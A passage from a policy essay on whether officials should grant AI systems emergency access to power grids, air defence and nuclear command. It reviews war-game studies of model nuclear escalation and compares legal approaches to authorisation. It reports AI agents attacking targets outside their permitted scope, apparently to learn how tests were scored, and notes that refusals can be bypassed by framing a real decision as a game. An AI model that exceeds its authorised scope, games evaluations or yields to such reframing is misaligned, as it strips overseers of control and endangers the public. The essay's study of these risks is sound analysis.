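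At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and in 76% the escalation reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear attacks happened three times.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
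| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

The wins leave out games in which a model played itself.

Only one of the three all-out attacks was deliberate, and Gemini chose it. The other two happened because the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's choices, which were a final warning in one game and, in the other, a campaign of tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, so they may have raised some of the other figures in the table too.

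The deadline results matter most for emergency access, because requests for it almost always come with a deadline. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn maximum. In the other 12, time ran out after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever then held more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one game out of six and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in all eight games and won six. Anyone who had tested it only without a deadline would have called it cautious, perhaps too cautious to be useful. In one deadline game it showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini cited that record just before GPT-5.2 launched its tactical strikes. Payne concludes that safety tests have to vary the time pressure as well as the scenario.

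However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the games' other frightening features, because only certain scenarios had deadlines. In one of these, the briefing warned that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". A model that attacks after reading this may be responding more to the briefing than to the deadline. Payne acknowledges the problem, but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadlines were responsible. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would settle the question.

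The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Threats of strategic attack earned little until somebody had used a nuclear weapon. These rules make it less surprising that, as Payne also found, no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing badly. Giving ground moves a leader closer to defeat in the game, though it may save the country in real life. Still, the models didn't offer even symbolic concessions, and an adviser who never suggests one would be a poor adviser in a real crisis. Nuclear pressure didn't work particularly well, since opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level move.

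### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with short questions instead of long games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios: 76 on escalation in a crisis, and 25 each on arms control, on stopping another state's nuclear programme, and on whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers put different real countries in the decision-maker's place and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

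In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model must recommend one of five responses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The table shows each model's answers across all the escalation scenarios, with the two conventional options combined.

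| Model | No escalation | Conventional threat or force | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts with the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.5% | 44.6% | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.9% | 41.8% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55.4% | 36.3% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.8% | 29.0% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32.4% | 44.7% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
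| GPT-5.2 | 36.4% | 48.5% | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.0% | 50.3% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 45.2% | 39.3% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |

Every model recommended nuclear use far less than the 20% of the time expected by chance. But GLM and DeepSeek recommended nuclear threats about as often as would be expected by chance.

Unstable answers are a bigger problem for anyone who needs advice quickly. On average, a model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks only once cannot tell whether asking again would produce the opposite advice. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often.

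Changing the country being advised had a larger effect than changing the wording. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Part of the gap may reflect real differences in strategy, since some states threaten early nuclear use. To test wording, the researchers added sentences suggesting that the threat was existential and that some decision-makers favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This clearly raised the share of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The researchers did not test deadlines, so their results neither support nor undermine Payne's.

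A model's restraint in a crisis is also a poor guide to its advice on other nuclear questions. Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model but rejected cooperation on arms control 69% of the time. All eight models, however, advised against building nuclear weapons in about 99% or more of their answers.

The multiple-choice format leaves out some of the best answers. Four of the five options escalate, and none lets the model ask for more information, consult an ally or offer a conditional deal. Officers ended the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking the displays against the sensors, which a model taking this test could not have recommended. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, the models chose it 19% of the time, often to combine or qualify the listed options.

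### What a simulated launch can show

GPT-5.2 took both of these tests and a third, and its results differed widely. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of the benchmark's escalation answers, but used tactical nuclear weapons in nine of its 14 games for Payne. In the third test, from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), it launched in at least 93% of runs in every condition. Touchent described a board game in which only the model's side had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. In the prompt, Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win, but did not mention civilians. A model evidently has no single launch rate, so none of these figures can be used as the chance of grave harm in the break-even test.

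Small changes to a prompt that few officials would expect to matter, such as an instruction about which language to reason in, can greatly affect a model's decisions about nuclear war. When its side was winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. In a follow-up experiment, adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the rate to 93%. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Each figure rests on only 30 runs, but the gaps between 0% and 40% and between 40% and 93% are too large to put down to chance.

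Sceptics of this research can argue that the models are role-playing. Someone who destroys a capital in a board game has not shown any willingness to kill, and a model may likewise be producing the move that suits the story. Touchent's experience supports this objection, since several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused when asked directly about a nuclear strike but answered when the question was framed as a move in a game.

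But this also shows how easily an attacker or an impatient staff officer could get around a refusal by presenting a real decision as a game. An AI system usually can't tell from its inputs alone whether a crisis is real. In 1979 NORAD's computers displayed a simulated attack as a real one, and an AI system could make the opposite mistake by treating real warnings as an exercise.

People escalate in war games too, so a high rate of simulated launches doesn't show that a model would do worse than the officials on duty. Premise 2 needs a direct comparison of models and people. Of the studies described here, only Lamparth and colleagues' made one, with older models and no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from human experts and recommend that future researchers collect them. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962,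 but he warns against trusting the human record too much. That record covers only about 80 years, and every crisis between great powers in that time ended without nuclear use, perhaps partly through luck.

The models in these studies produced only text. They were not connected to sensors, interceptors or breakers, or asked to run a power grid. The results are therefore most relevant to an AI system that advises leaders on war and peace, and offer very little evidence about requests (b) and (c). Bad advice can still do harm because people tend to defer to machines, but a person would have to act on it first.

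### Whether AI agents kept to their limits

For requests (b), (c) and (d), it matters at least as much whether the AI system does only what officials have authorised. The largest known failure of this kind happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to work out how the test was scored. An agent can break its limits without a hostile aim, and a badly chosen measure of success may be enough to make it do so.

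OpenAI was also slow to find out. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. The six-hour grant in request (b) would have ended long before anyone discovered a violation like this.

In a similar case, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. People were partly to blame because they had set up the evaluations wrongly.

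The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has produced the most useful numbers, because it counted failures over repeated runs. The Next Web reported the results in September. In a fully simulated environment, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, attacked targets outside its permitted scope without being asked in 29.2% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Astra ran without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block dangerous hacking, so the result probably overstates the risk from the version on public sale. But a government that wants help against a cyberattack may well ask for a version with looser filters, because the ordinary ones could also block legitimate defensive work.

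Later in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. One reason was that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters.

Nobody can calculate from this evidence how often an agent would exceed its limits while operating breakers. Most of it comes from hacking tests, in which the task itself invites an agent to look for ways around barriers, and companies and journalists report failures far more often than normal operation. The evidence does show that written instructions and a supposedly sealed test environment have failed at two of the leading AI companies, whose staff know these models better than control-room staff would.

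### Whether tighter configuration would help

Supporters of military AI can reply that any competent force would choose a model's settings, write its instructions, restrict its tools and test the whole system before using it. Jensen and colleagues agree that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the versions they tested, and want such systems evaluated separately.

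The best evidence for this reply concerns judgement. Elbaum and Panter reran part of Rivera and colleagues' war game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tried two simple changes. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt, asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, cut the score by 57%, and the model took no nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

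The results show that anyone who tests only the default settings may overstate the danger. But the experiments used one small model and a scenario that began in peacetime. The score also measures only escalation, not whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that always surrendered would score very well. If adding 50 words to a prompt can make a model much less aggressive, a different addition can probably make it more aggressive, and in a crisis several frightened people may be adding to the prompt.

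There is much weaker evidence that configuration keeps an agent within its scope. Army Cyber Command says its network agents have not strayed, but this is only a self-assessment. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because it shows that tests can catch a scope problem before a model is released to the public. But OpenAI could delay the release indefinitely, while officials in an emergency may have only hours. They could rely on earlier tests, provided those tests covered the version they were about to connect. The version matters because failure rates can differ widely between models. In the UK results, Astra's rate was more than four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

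## Deciding each case, compared with bans, standing rules and advance delegation

Officials who first think about access during a crisis will have hours at most to test an AI system, and perhaps only minutes. They could have settled much of the question earlier. Governments can decide about access in four ways, which differ mainly in when the decision happens and how much judgement remains for the crisis itself:

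- A ban rules out a kind of access in all circumstances.
- A standing rule, fixed beforehand, permits or forbids an action whenever its stated conditions hold.
- Advance delegation, often called predelegation, gives a subordinate or a machine authority, before a crisis, to act in it without a fresh order.
- Case-by-case authorisation means that officials decide each request for access on its own facts.

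All four have a history in weapons or power grids, and most of that history is older than today's AI.

### Bans and the promises about nuclear weapons

A ban makes most sense when the worst outcome of an action is so bad that no amount of testing could justify letting an AI system take that action. For example, a government loses little by ruling out AI control of a nuclear launch. A ban also protects tired officials from persuasion. If an attacker stages an alarm to get an AI system connected, the officials have no authority to approve the connection.

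Bans usually fail because they are worded too broadly, which blocks useful help, or too narrowly, which permits dangerous steps closely related to the forbidden one.

The main commitments on AI and nuclear weapons are quite narrow. They began in the United States, where an advisory commission on AI recommended restrictions in 2021. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he proposed such a commitment at the White House that year, Defense Department officials found it odd and asked why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions. He thinks a sentence on it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of US nuclear policy, partly because the department had bigger worries. His account is a good argument for making bans early, because agreement is easier to reach while nobody wants what they forbid.

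Britain and France adopted versions of the promise later in 2022. In a joint text, the three governments promise "human control and involvement" in the same critical actions that the American sentence covers. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi issued a shorter statement. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement, but that it showed both countries had the same intent.

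*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the U.S. Congress' annual defence act, also makes it policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill with a stricter rule, but its passage through the full Congress was uncertain (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

| Commitment | Operative words | Warning and advice | Relaying orders |
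|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A "human in the loop" whenever actions are "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | Included if "critical" | Included if "critical" |
| US–China statement, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Left open | Left open |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Same section welcomes AI in early warning | Included, along with the validation of messages |
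| Senate committee bill, 2026 | No AI in a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Left open | Probably left open |

The US–China wording would allow an AI system to detect an attack, estimate its size, recommend a response and transmit the president's order, as long as a person made the decision. The 2022 sentence is much broader, since "informing" covers warning and advice. But a duty officer who reads an AI summary and passes it on also counts as a human in the loop, even if the summary is wrong and the officer cannot check it. The sentence is also only a policy statement, so a later administration can replace it.

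The 2025 act is the most relevant to request (d), for relaying orders on the launch network. It lists validating communications from command authorities among the safeguards that AI should not compromise. But an official who sincerely believed the system would relay orders accurately could grant the request and think the policy allowed it. The section includes no penalty and no procedure for settling the point.

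McGuire, who wants AI in early warning, would not see the gap there as a defect. A total ban on AI in NC3 would also rule out checking software that might have shortened the alarms of 1980. But the narrower ban does nothing to stop false warnings from misleading the president at the moment of decision. The Senate bill has a similar gap, because it would not bar AI from choosing nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed such a bar in a separate bill eight days earlier.

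Outsiders cannot easily check whether a government keeps these promises because, as Vaddi points out, armed forces keep their use of AI secret. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. There is little sign of that happening soon. In 2025 a large majority of the UN General Assembly backed a resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

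None of these commitments covers request (b), for control of the grid's breakers, or request (c), for assigning interceptors. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the United States has not banned autonomous weapons in general either, although about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban.

### Standing rules on power grids and warships

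A standing rule can work when events move too fast for an official to decide each case. Power companies rely on one called under-frequency load shedding. If a grid loses generation, its frequency falls below the normal 50 or 60 hertz. Relays at substations measure the frequency and disconnect preselected blocks of customers at set thresholds until demand matches the remaining generation.

On 9 August 2019, Britain's grid lost a large offshore wind farm and a gas power station within moments of a lightning strike. When the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, relays disconnected about a million customers. The frequency recovered within minutes, and everybody had power again within about 45 minutes. Engineers had decided long before which customers would lose power, so nobody had to choose during the emergency.

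Warships have comparable rules for the Phalanx gun, a ship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, the gun uses radar to find and track fast incoming objects, and fires without waiting for approval. The crew decides when to switch this mode on and can switch it off.

The Pentagon has turned its acceptance of such systems into a standing permission. The current text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, but the directive exempts some defensive ones. To qualify for the exemption that matters most here, a weapon must meet all of these conditions:

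- an operator supervises it and can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable;
- it selects and engages "materiel", meaning equipment, and not people;
- it provides local defence against attacks that are urgent or that come in overwhelming numbers;
- it protects a base with people on it, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people aboard.

Each condition makes the trigger narrower or a mistake less harmful. Few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. A relay's trigger is even simpler, because it measures one physical quantity on site, which an intruder in a distant control room can't easily falsify. In both cases the machine can respond in only one way, so engineers can test the whole rule, and the people who live with it know roughly the worst it could do.

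Standing rules fail when their conditions are met in a situation their writers never had in mind. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship *Missouri* released chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar, to protect itself from an incoming missile. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode on a nearby American frigate locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. A standing rule can also act too slowly, as load shedding did in South Australia in 2016.

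The good record of these machines does not show that a general-purpose AI system would perform as well. Under request (b), the system would choose breakers across a region during an attack, and no single measurement determines the right choice. The models' unstable answers to Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions suggest that it may not even make the same choice twice. Engineers could still write a standing rule for part of the job, such as allowing the system to isolate one named substation if a separate meter there showed dangerous current. But a simple relay could probably follow that rule without AI.

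### Advance delegation: Eisenhower and Perimeter

Leaders delegate in advance when they fear they will be unreachable. In 1957 President Eisenhower approved a secret policy that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons in response to an attack if they had no time, or no working connection, to get a decision from him. The commanders had detailed instructions by the end of 1959. Unlike a standing rule, delegation leaves a judgement to somebody. A commander under attack had to decide whether the president was out of reach and whether the attack justified a nuclear response.

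Such delegation can make a country safer. An enemy gains less from killing the president if commanders can still retaliate, and a president who knows this has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But a commander with incomplete information could then make a decision for the whole country. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

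The Soviet Union built a partly automated system in the 1980s in response to the same fear. Much about the system, called Perimeter or the Dead Hand, is still uncertain. In the usual account, the leadership would switch it on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the high command was lost, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles. The designers reportedly considered leaving out the crew, but kept it.

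Perimeter is the closest historical parallel to request (d), because its rockets relayed launch orders. It also shows a weakness of delegation, which is that the authority takes effect when communications fail, so whoever holds it must act when the facts are hardest to check. Perimeter's crew, for example, would not have been able to call Moscow to find out whether it had been destroyed.

Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, doubts that AI would make much difference by then. He says that if a war has killed so many leaders that some colonel has to decide about nuclear weapons, the situation is already terrible whoever decides. That may be true if the leaders are dead, but a delegation can also take effect by mistake, for example when a cyberattack cuts off a healthy president. A sceptical colonel could then prevent a war.

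Delegating to an AI system could also repeat one error across several command posts, because copies of the same model would probably all misjudge the same evidence in the same way. A human commander's misjudgement may stay within one command, and a colleague elsewhere may see the same evidence and disagree.

### Case by case: the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the closest US equivalent to a case-by-case procedure for machines that use force. An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them in the first, and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief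 technology officer and the most prominent advocate of autonomous missile defence, holds the research post, so he would help decide whether to approve such a system for development.

Before development, the officials must verify that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will stop or ask for further instructions if it cannot. Before the weapon enters service, they must confirm that realistic tests have covered what an enemy might do, that operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and that lawyers have finished their review. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially. Replacing the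 rule-based software in an air-defence system with a general-purpose AI model would surely be a substantial change.

These are sensible questions for any emergency authorisation too, but the procedure would apply to few of the requests in the invented case. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. Requests (a) and (b), which concern a power grid, therefore fall outside it, and (d) probably does too. Request (c) might not need a senior review if an operator supervised the system and it defended only a military base. Defending a city seems to fall outside this exemption, which is for installations and crewed platforms. A regional commander may not use a weapon outside the exemptions without the special approval.

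There is little public evidence of how well the review works. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The outlet wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review or that officials had waived the review. Congress has since ordered annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service.

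In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirements. The directive does not define urgent military need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole, and is right that it covers the very cases in which people are most likely to make a mistake. The waiver applies only to the senior review, so the directive still requires testing, trained operators and a legal review. However, the three officials who would have confirmed that this work was done are no longer involved.

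Under the U.S. Congress' defence act for fiscal year 2026 (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*), the defence secretary must notify the defence committees of every waiver in writing within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the system and the expected duration. This discourages casual waivers and leaves a record, but it cannot stop a bad one, because members of Congress could learn of a six-hour grant almost a month after it ended.

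The directive may change soon. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, until about 3 September. On 13 August the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version, and no new version seems to have become public by early December. The department may have finished one without publishing it, but the law requires it to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days.

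An update could settle the more basic problem of what the procedure applies to. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap. In a case-by-case system, whoever controls the definition decides which cases get reviewed. The Senate committee's bill would write the existing review into law and add a record of failures and near misses. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more freedom to set its own rules.

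### The counter-drone memo of September 2026

People can die while a request waits for careful review, a risk that Directive 3000.09 does not measure. Hegseth tried to draw attention to that risk in a memo of 28 September 2026 on equipment for detecting and stopping drones. ExecutiveGov reports that commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to the task force in charge of counter-drone work. If an approving office has not answered after 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office.

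Approving offices must also issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. They must accept relevant evidence from other parts of the government so that a system doesn't repeat a safety review unless something important has changed. Lawyers should normally finish their work within ten days of getting the information they need.

Unauthorised drones have flown over US bases in growing numbers, some reportedly in coordinated swarms, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Hegseth's corrected memo on countering them, dated 5 November, instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The changes Vincent reports mainly concern which lawyers handle the reviews.

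The memo covers the approval of equipment, not emergency access for an AI system. According to the Pentagon's press release, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. An officer may get a drone jammer faster, but has no wider permission to switch it on. The memo's deadlines are also unsuitable for emergency access, because 30 days, though quick for procurement, is far too slow during a missile attack.

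Several of its ideas would still improve emergency authorisation. Officials should have to consider the harm that refusing could cause, and one agency's test evidence should be available to others before a crisis. Its treatment of unanswered requests is also good. They go to a higher office, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they count as approved.

The signed explanation is harder to copy safely, because the accounts describe one for refusals but no equivalent for approvals. An official who refuses has to sign the explanation, and may later have to defend it to a superior who has called such delays self-imposed restrictions, so approving is easier. That bias may be acceptable for a tested jammer, because the worst error is limited and well understood, but it would be reckless for access to launch communications. In the terms of the break-even test, officials would have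 to justify ignoring the expected loss from the threat (p × g × L), but could ignore the expected harm from the AI system (m × H) without explanation. A fair rule for emergency access would require a signature for either decision, with estimates of both the loss and the harm.

Interim approval also depends on what testing can show. A government can test a jammer on practice drones for a week and learn a lot about its risks. There is much less evidence on whether AI agents stay within their limits, and some of it is unfavourable, so few agents would qualify for write access under the memo's standard of low or manageable risk.

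### Settling categories in calm and deciding activation in the crisis

The great advantage of deciding each case is that officials know the facts. Nobody in peacetime would have written a rule for a grid attack that coincides with an ambiguous missile warning and an unfamiliar intruder. A ban might forbid the one measure that would keep hospitals supplied, while a standing rule might take effect in conditions its drafters never imagined. Officials deciding during the emergency can see that the grid attack is real and the missile warning is doubtful, and treat the two differently.

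Officials also have to decide during the emergency, when they are tired and frightened and have no time to test anything. The data they are looking at may have been falsified by an attacker. Refusing feels like doing nothing, so officials in this position are likely to grant too much, and once they have granted one request, a similar one looks reasonable.

A mixed approach keeps much of the advantage. In calm conditions, a government sorts possible access into categories, builds and tests whatever it may want to use, and rules out what it will never use. In the crisis, officials decide only whether to activate something from the permitted list. Air-defence crews have worked this way for decades, since engineers and commanders define the automatic mode beforehand and the crew decides when to switch it on. For the invented case, the division could look like this:

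| Request | Settled beforehand | Decided in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Read grid data and advise | Standing permission for a tested, read-only connection | Whether the data are still trustworthy |
| (b) Operate breakers | A tested system, a list of breakers and a named official who may activate it | Whether to activate it, and for which breakers on the list |
| (c) Assign interceptors | Automatic modes of tested air-defence systems, with no general-purpose AI model | Whether to switch on the automatic mode |
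| (d) Relay launch orders | A ban without a waiver | Nothing |

This approach does not make every category safe, because an orderly activation procedure does not help much if the category itself is a bad idea. Perimeter, by most accounts, had the same structure, in which its designers set the conditions in peacetime and the leadership was to switch it on in a crisis.

Preparation also creates a danger. Request (b) requires engineers to connect the AI system to the breakers in advance, and an intruder or an impatient official can then try to turn the connection on. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the link physically disconnected until the named official acts, but someone must then be able to reach the plug. A utility that cannot protect an unused connection would do better not to build one.

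Some crises will still fall outside every category. A waiver open to any urgent request would undo the arrangement, because every request in an emergency is urgent. Officials can keep some discretion over lower levels of access. For an unforeseen problem, they could let an AI system read additional data and make recommendations, while people carry out the ones they accept. A novel crisis may require more than that, and people could die if officials keep to the limit. But an unforeseen use will not have been tested, so officials would have no evidence that the system could safely act on its own.

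## Conditions and stages for an emergency authorisation

Governments already have laws that let people use something in an emergency before it has passed the usual checks. The United States has one for medicines and another for wiretaps, and the European Union has one for AI systems. Their drafters had to settle who decides, on what evidence, for how long, and what happens if the decision was wrong. The same questions arise when officials want to connect an AI system to a power grid.

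### Three emergency permissions already in law

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, classifies some systems as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply. Before such a system goes into use, its provider must normally complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Under *Article 46*, the national regulator that enforces the Act may authorise the use of a specific system while the assessment is still going on. The regulator may do this only for exceptional reasons of public security, health and safety, environmental protection, or the protection of "key industrial and infrastructural assets". The authorisation lasts for "a limited period", but the article does not set a number of days.

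Article 46 relaxes the procedure, but the regulator may still grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, including those on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. It then informs the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 calendar days to object. If the Commission finds the permission unjustified, the regulator must withdraw it.

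Police and civil protection authorities, but not power companies, have a faster route. When public security or an imminent threat to life makes the case urgent, they may start using a system without permission, as long as they request it during or soon after the use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard all the results. Officers can delete a list of suspects, but discarding results doesn't reverse a physical action such as opening a circuit breaker.

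Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little effect for now. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's classification rules and main requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The rules will apply to AI in critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

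Request (b), for control of the breakers, would then almost certainly count as high-risk, since a malfunction could endanger people. Request (a), for reading data and advising, is harder to classify because it could fit either of two examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*. *Critical Infrastructure* classes a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns, but not if it warns the control room of a likely outage and leaves the precautions to the operator.

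Requests (c) and (d) fall outside the EU AI Act because Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government might try to stretch this exclusion to cover the power grid by calling a cyberattack a matter of national security. National security is hard to separate from public security in practice, according to an article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law.

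The emergency use authorisation of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much longer record. It involves two decisions, which FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* describes. The health secretary first declares that an emergency or threat justifies such authorisations, and the FDA then decides on each product. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* sets the test for products. The FDA must conclude that:

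- the threat can cause a serious or life-threatening condition;
- on all the available evidence, it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective;
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks;
- there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

This is a lower bar than ordinary approval (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021, *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations*), but the law attaches conditions. Each authorisation must state which diseases it covers. Manufacturers keep records, health workers report side effects, and patients are told what is still unknown about the product. The FDA publishes its reasons, reviews each authorisation periodically and can revoke it if the emergency ends, the product no longer meets the test, or public health requires revocation.

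In remarks published by the National Academies, Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the FDA, stressed the importance of being able to change course. The agency did so with hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. It authorised the drug for some hospital patients with covid-19 in March 2020 and revoked the authorisation 11 weeks later because the drug was unlikely to work.

Emergency use authorisations have two weaknesses as a model for AI access. First, they have no fixed end date and last until the health secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes them. The law provides for authorisations that last more than a year, in which case the government must tell the maker what stands in the way of full approval. Second, the law leaves the decisions to the agency's discretion, so courts have little power to review them.

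The rules on emergency surveillance are stricter on both points. The US government normally needs a judge's order before it wiretaps someone for foreign intelligence. In an emergency, the attorney general may authorise the surveillance first. Under the U.S. Code, the attorney general must reasonably determine that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would justify one, and must tell a judge at the time. The government must then submit a full application within seven days. Without a court order, the surveillance ends when agents have the information they wanted, when the judge refuses the application, or after seven days, whichever comes first. If no order is issued, the government generally cannot use what it collected as evidence.

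| | Article 46 | Emergency use authorisation | Emergency surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Exceptional reasons, and a system that meets the Act's requirements | Serious threat, probable net benefit, no adequate alternative | No time for a court order, and facts that would justify one |
| Who decides | National regulator | Health secretary declares; FDA authorises | Attorney general, who tells a judge |
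| Time limit | "Limited period" | None fixed | Seven days without a court order |
| Revocation | Regulator withdraws it if the Commission finds it unjustified | FDA revokes it | Judge refuses the application |

All of these laws would need changes to suit six hours of breaker control. The 15 days for objections and the seven days for a court application are both longer than the access itself, so a later reviewer could punish a bad decision but not prevent the harm. Copying the rule that a judge must be told of the surveillance when it begins would help more. For the grid, a duty officer at the energy regulator could get the same immediate notice, with the power to end the access.

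The FDA's standard of evidence is too low for write access. A patient may refuse an unapproved drug, and the law requires the FDA to make sure, as far as practicable, that patients know this. People who depend on a power grid can't opt out of an AI system's decisions about it. Article 46 is the better model here because it allows a system to be used in an emergency before its conformity assessment is finished, but only if the system meets the requirements.

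### Eight conditions, filled in for request (b)

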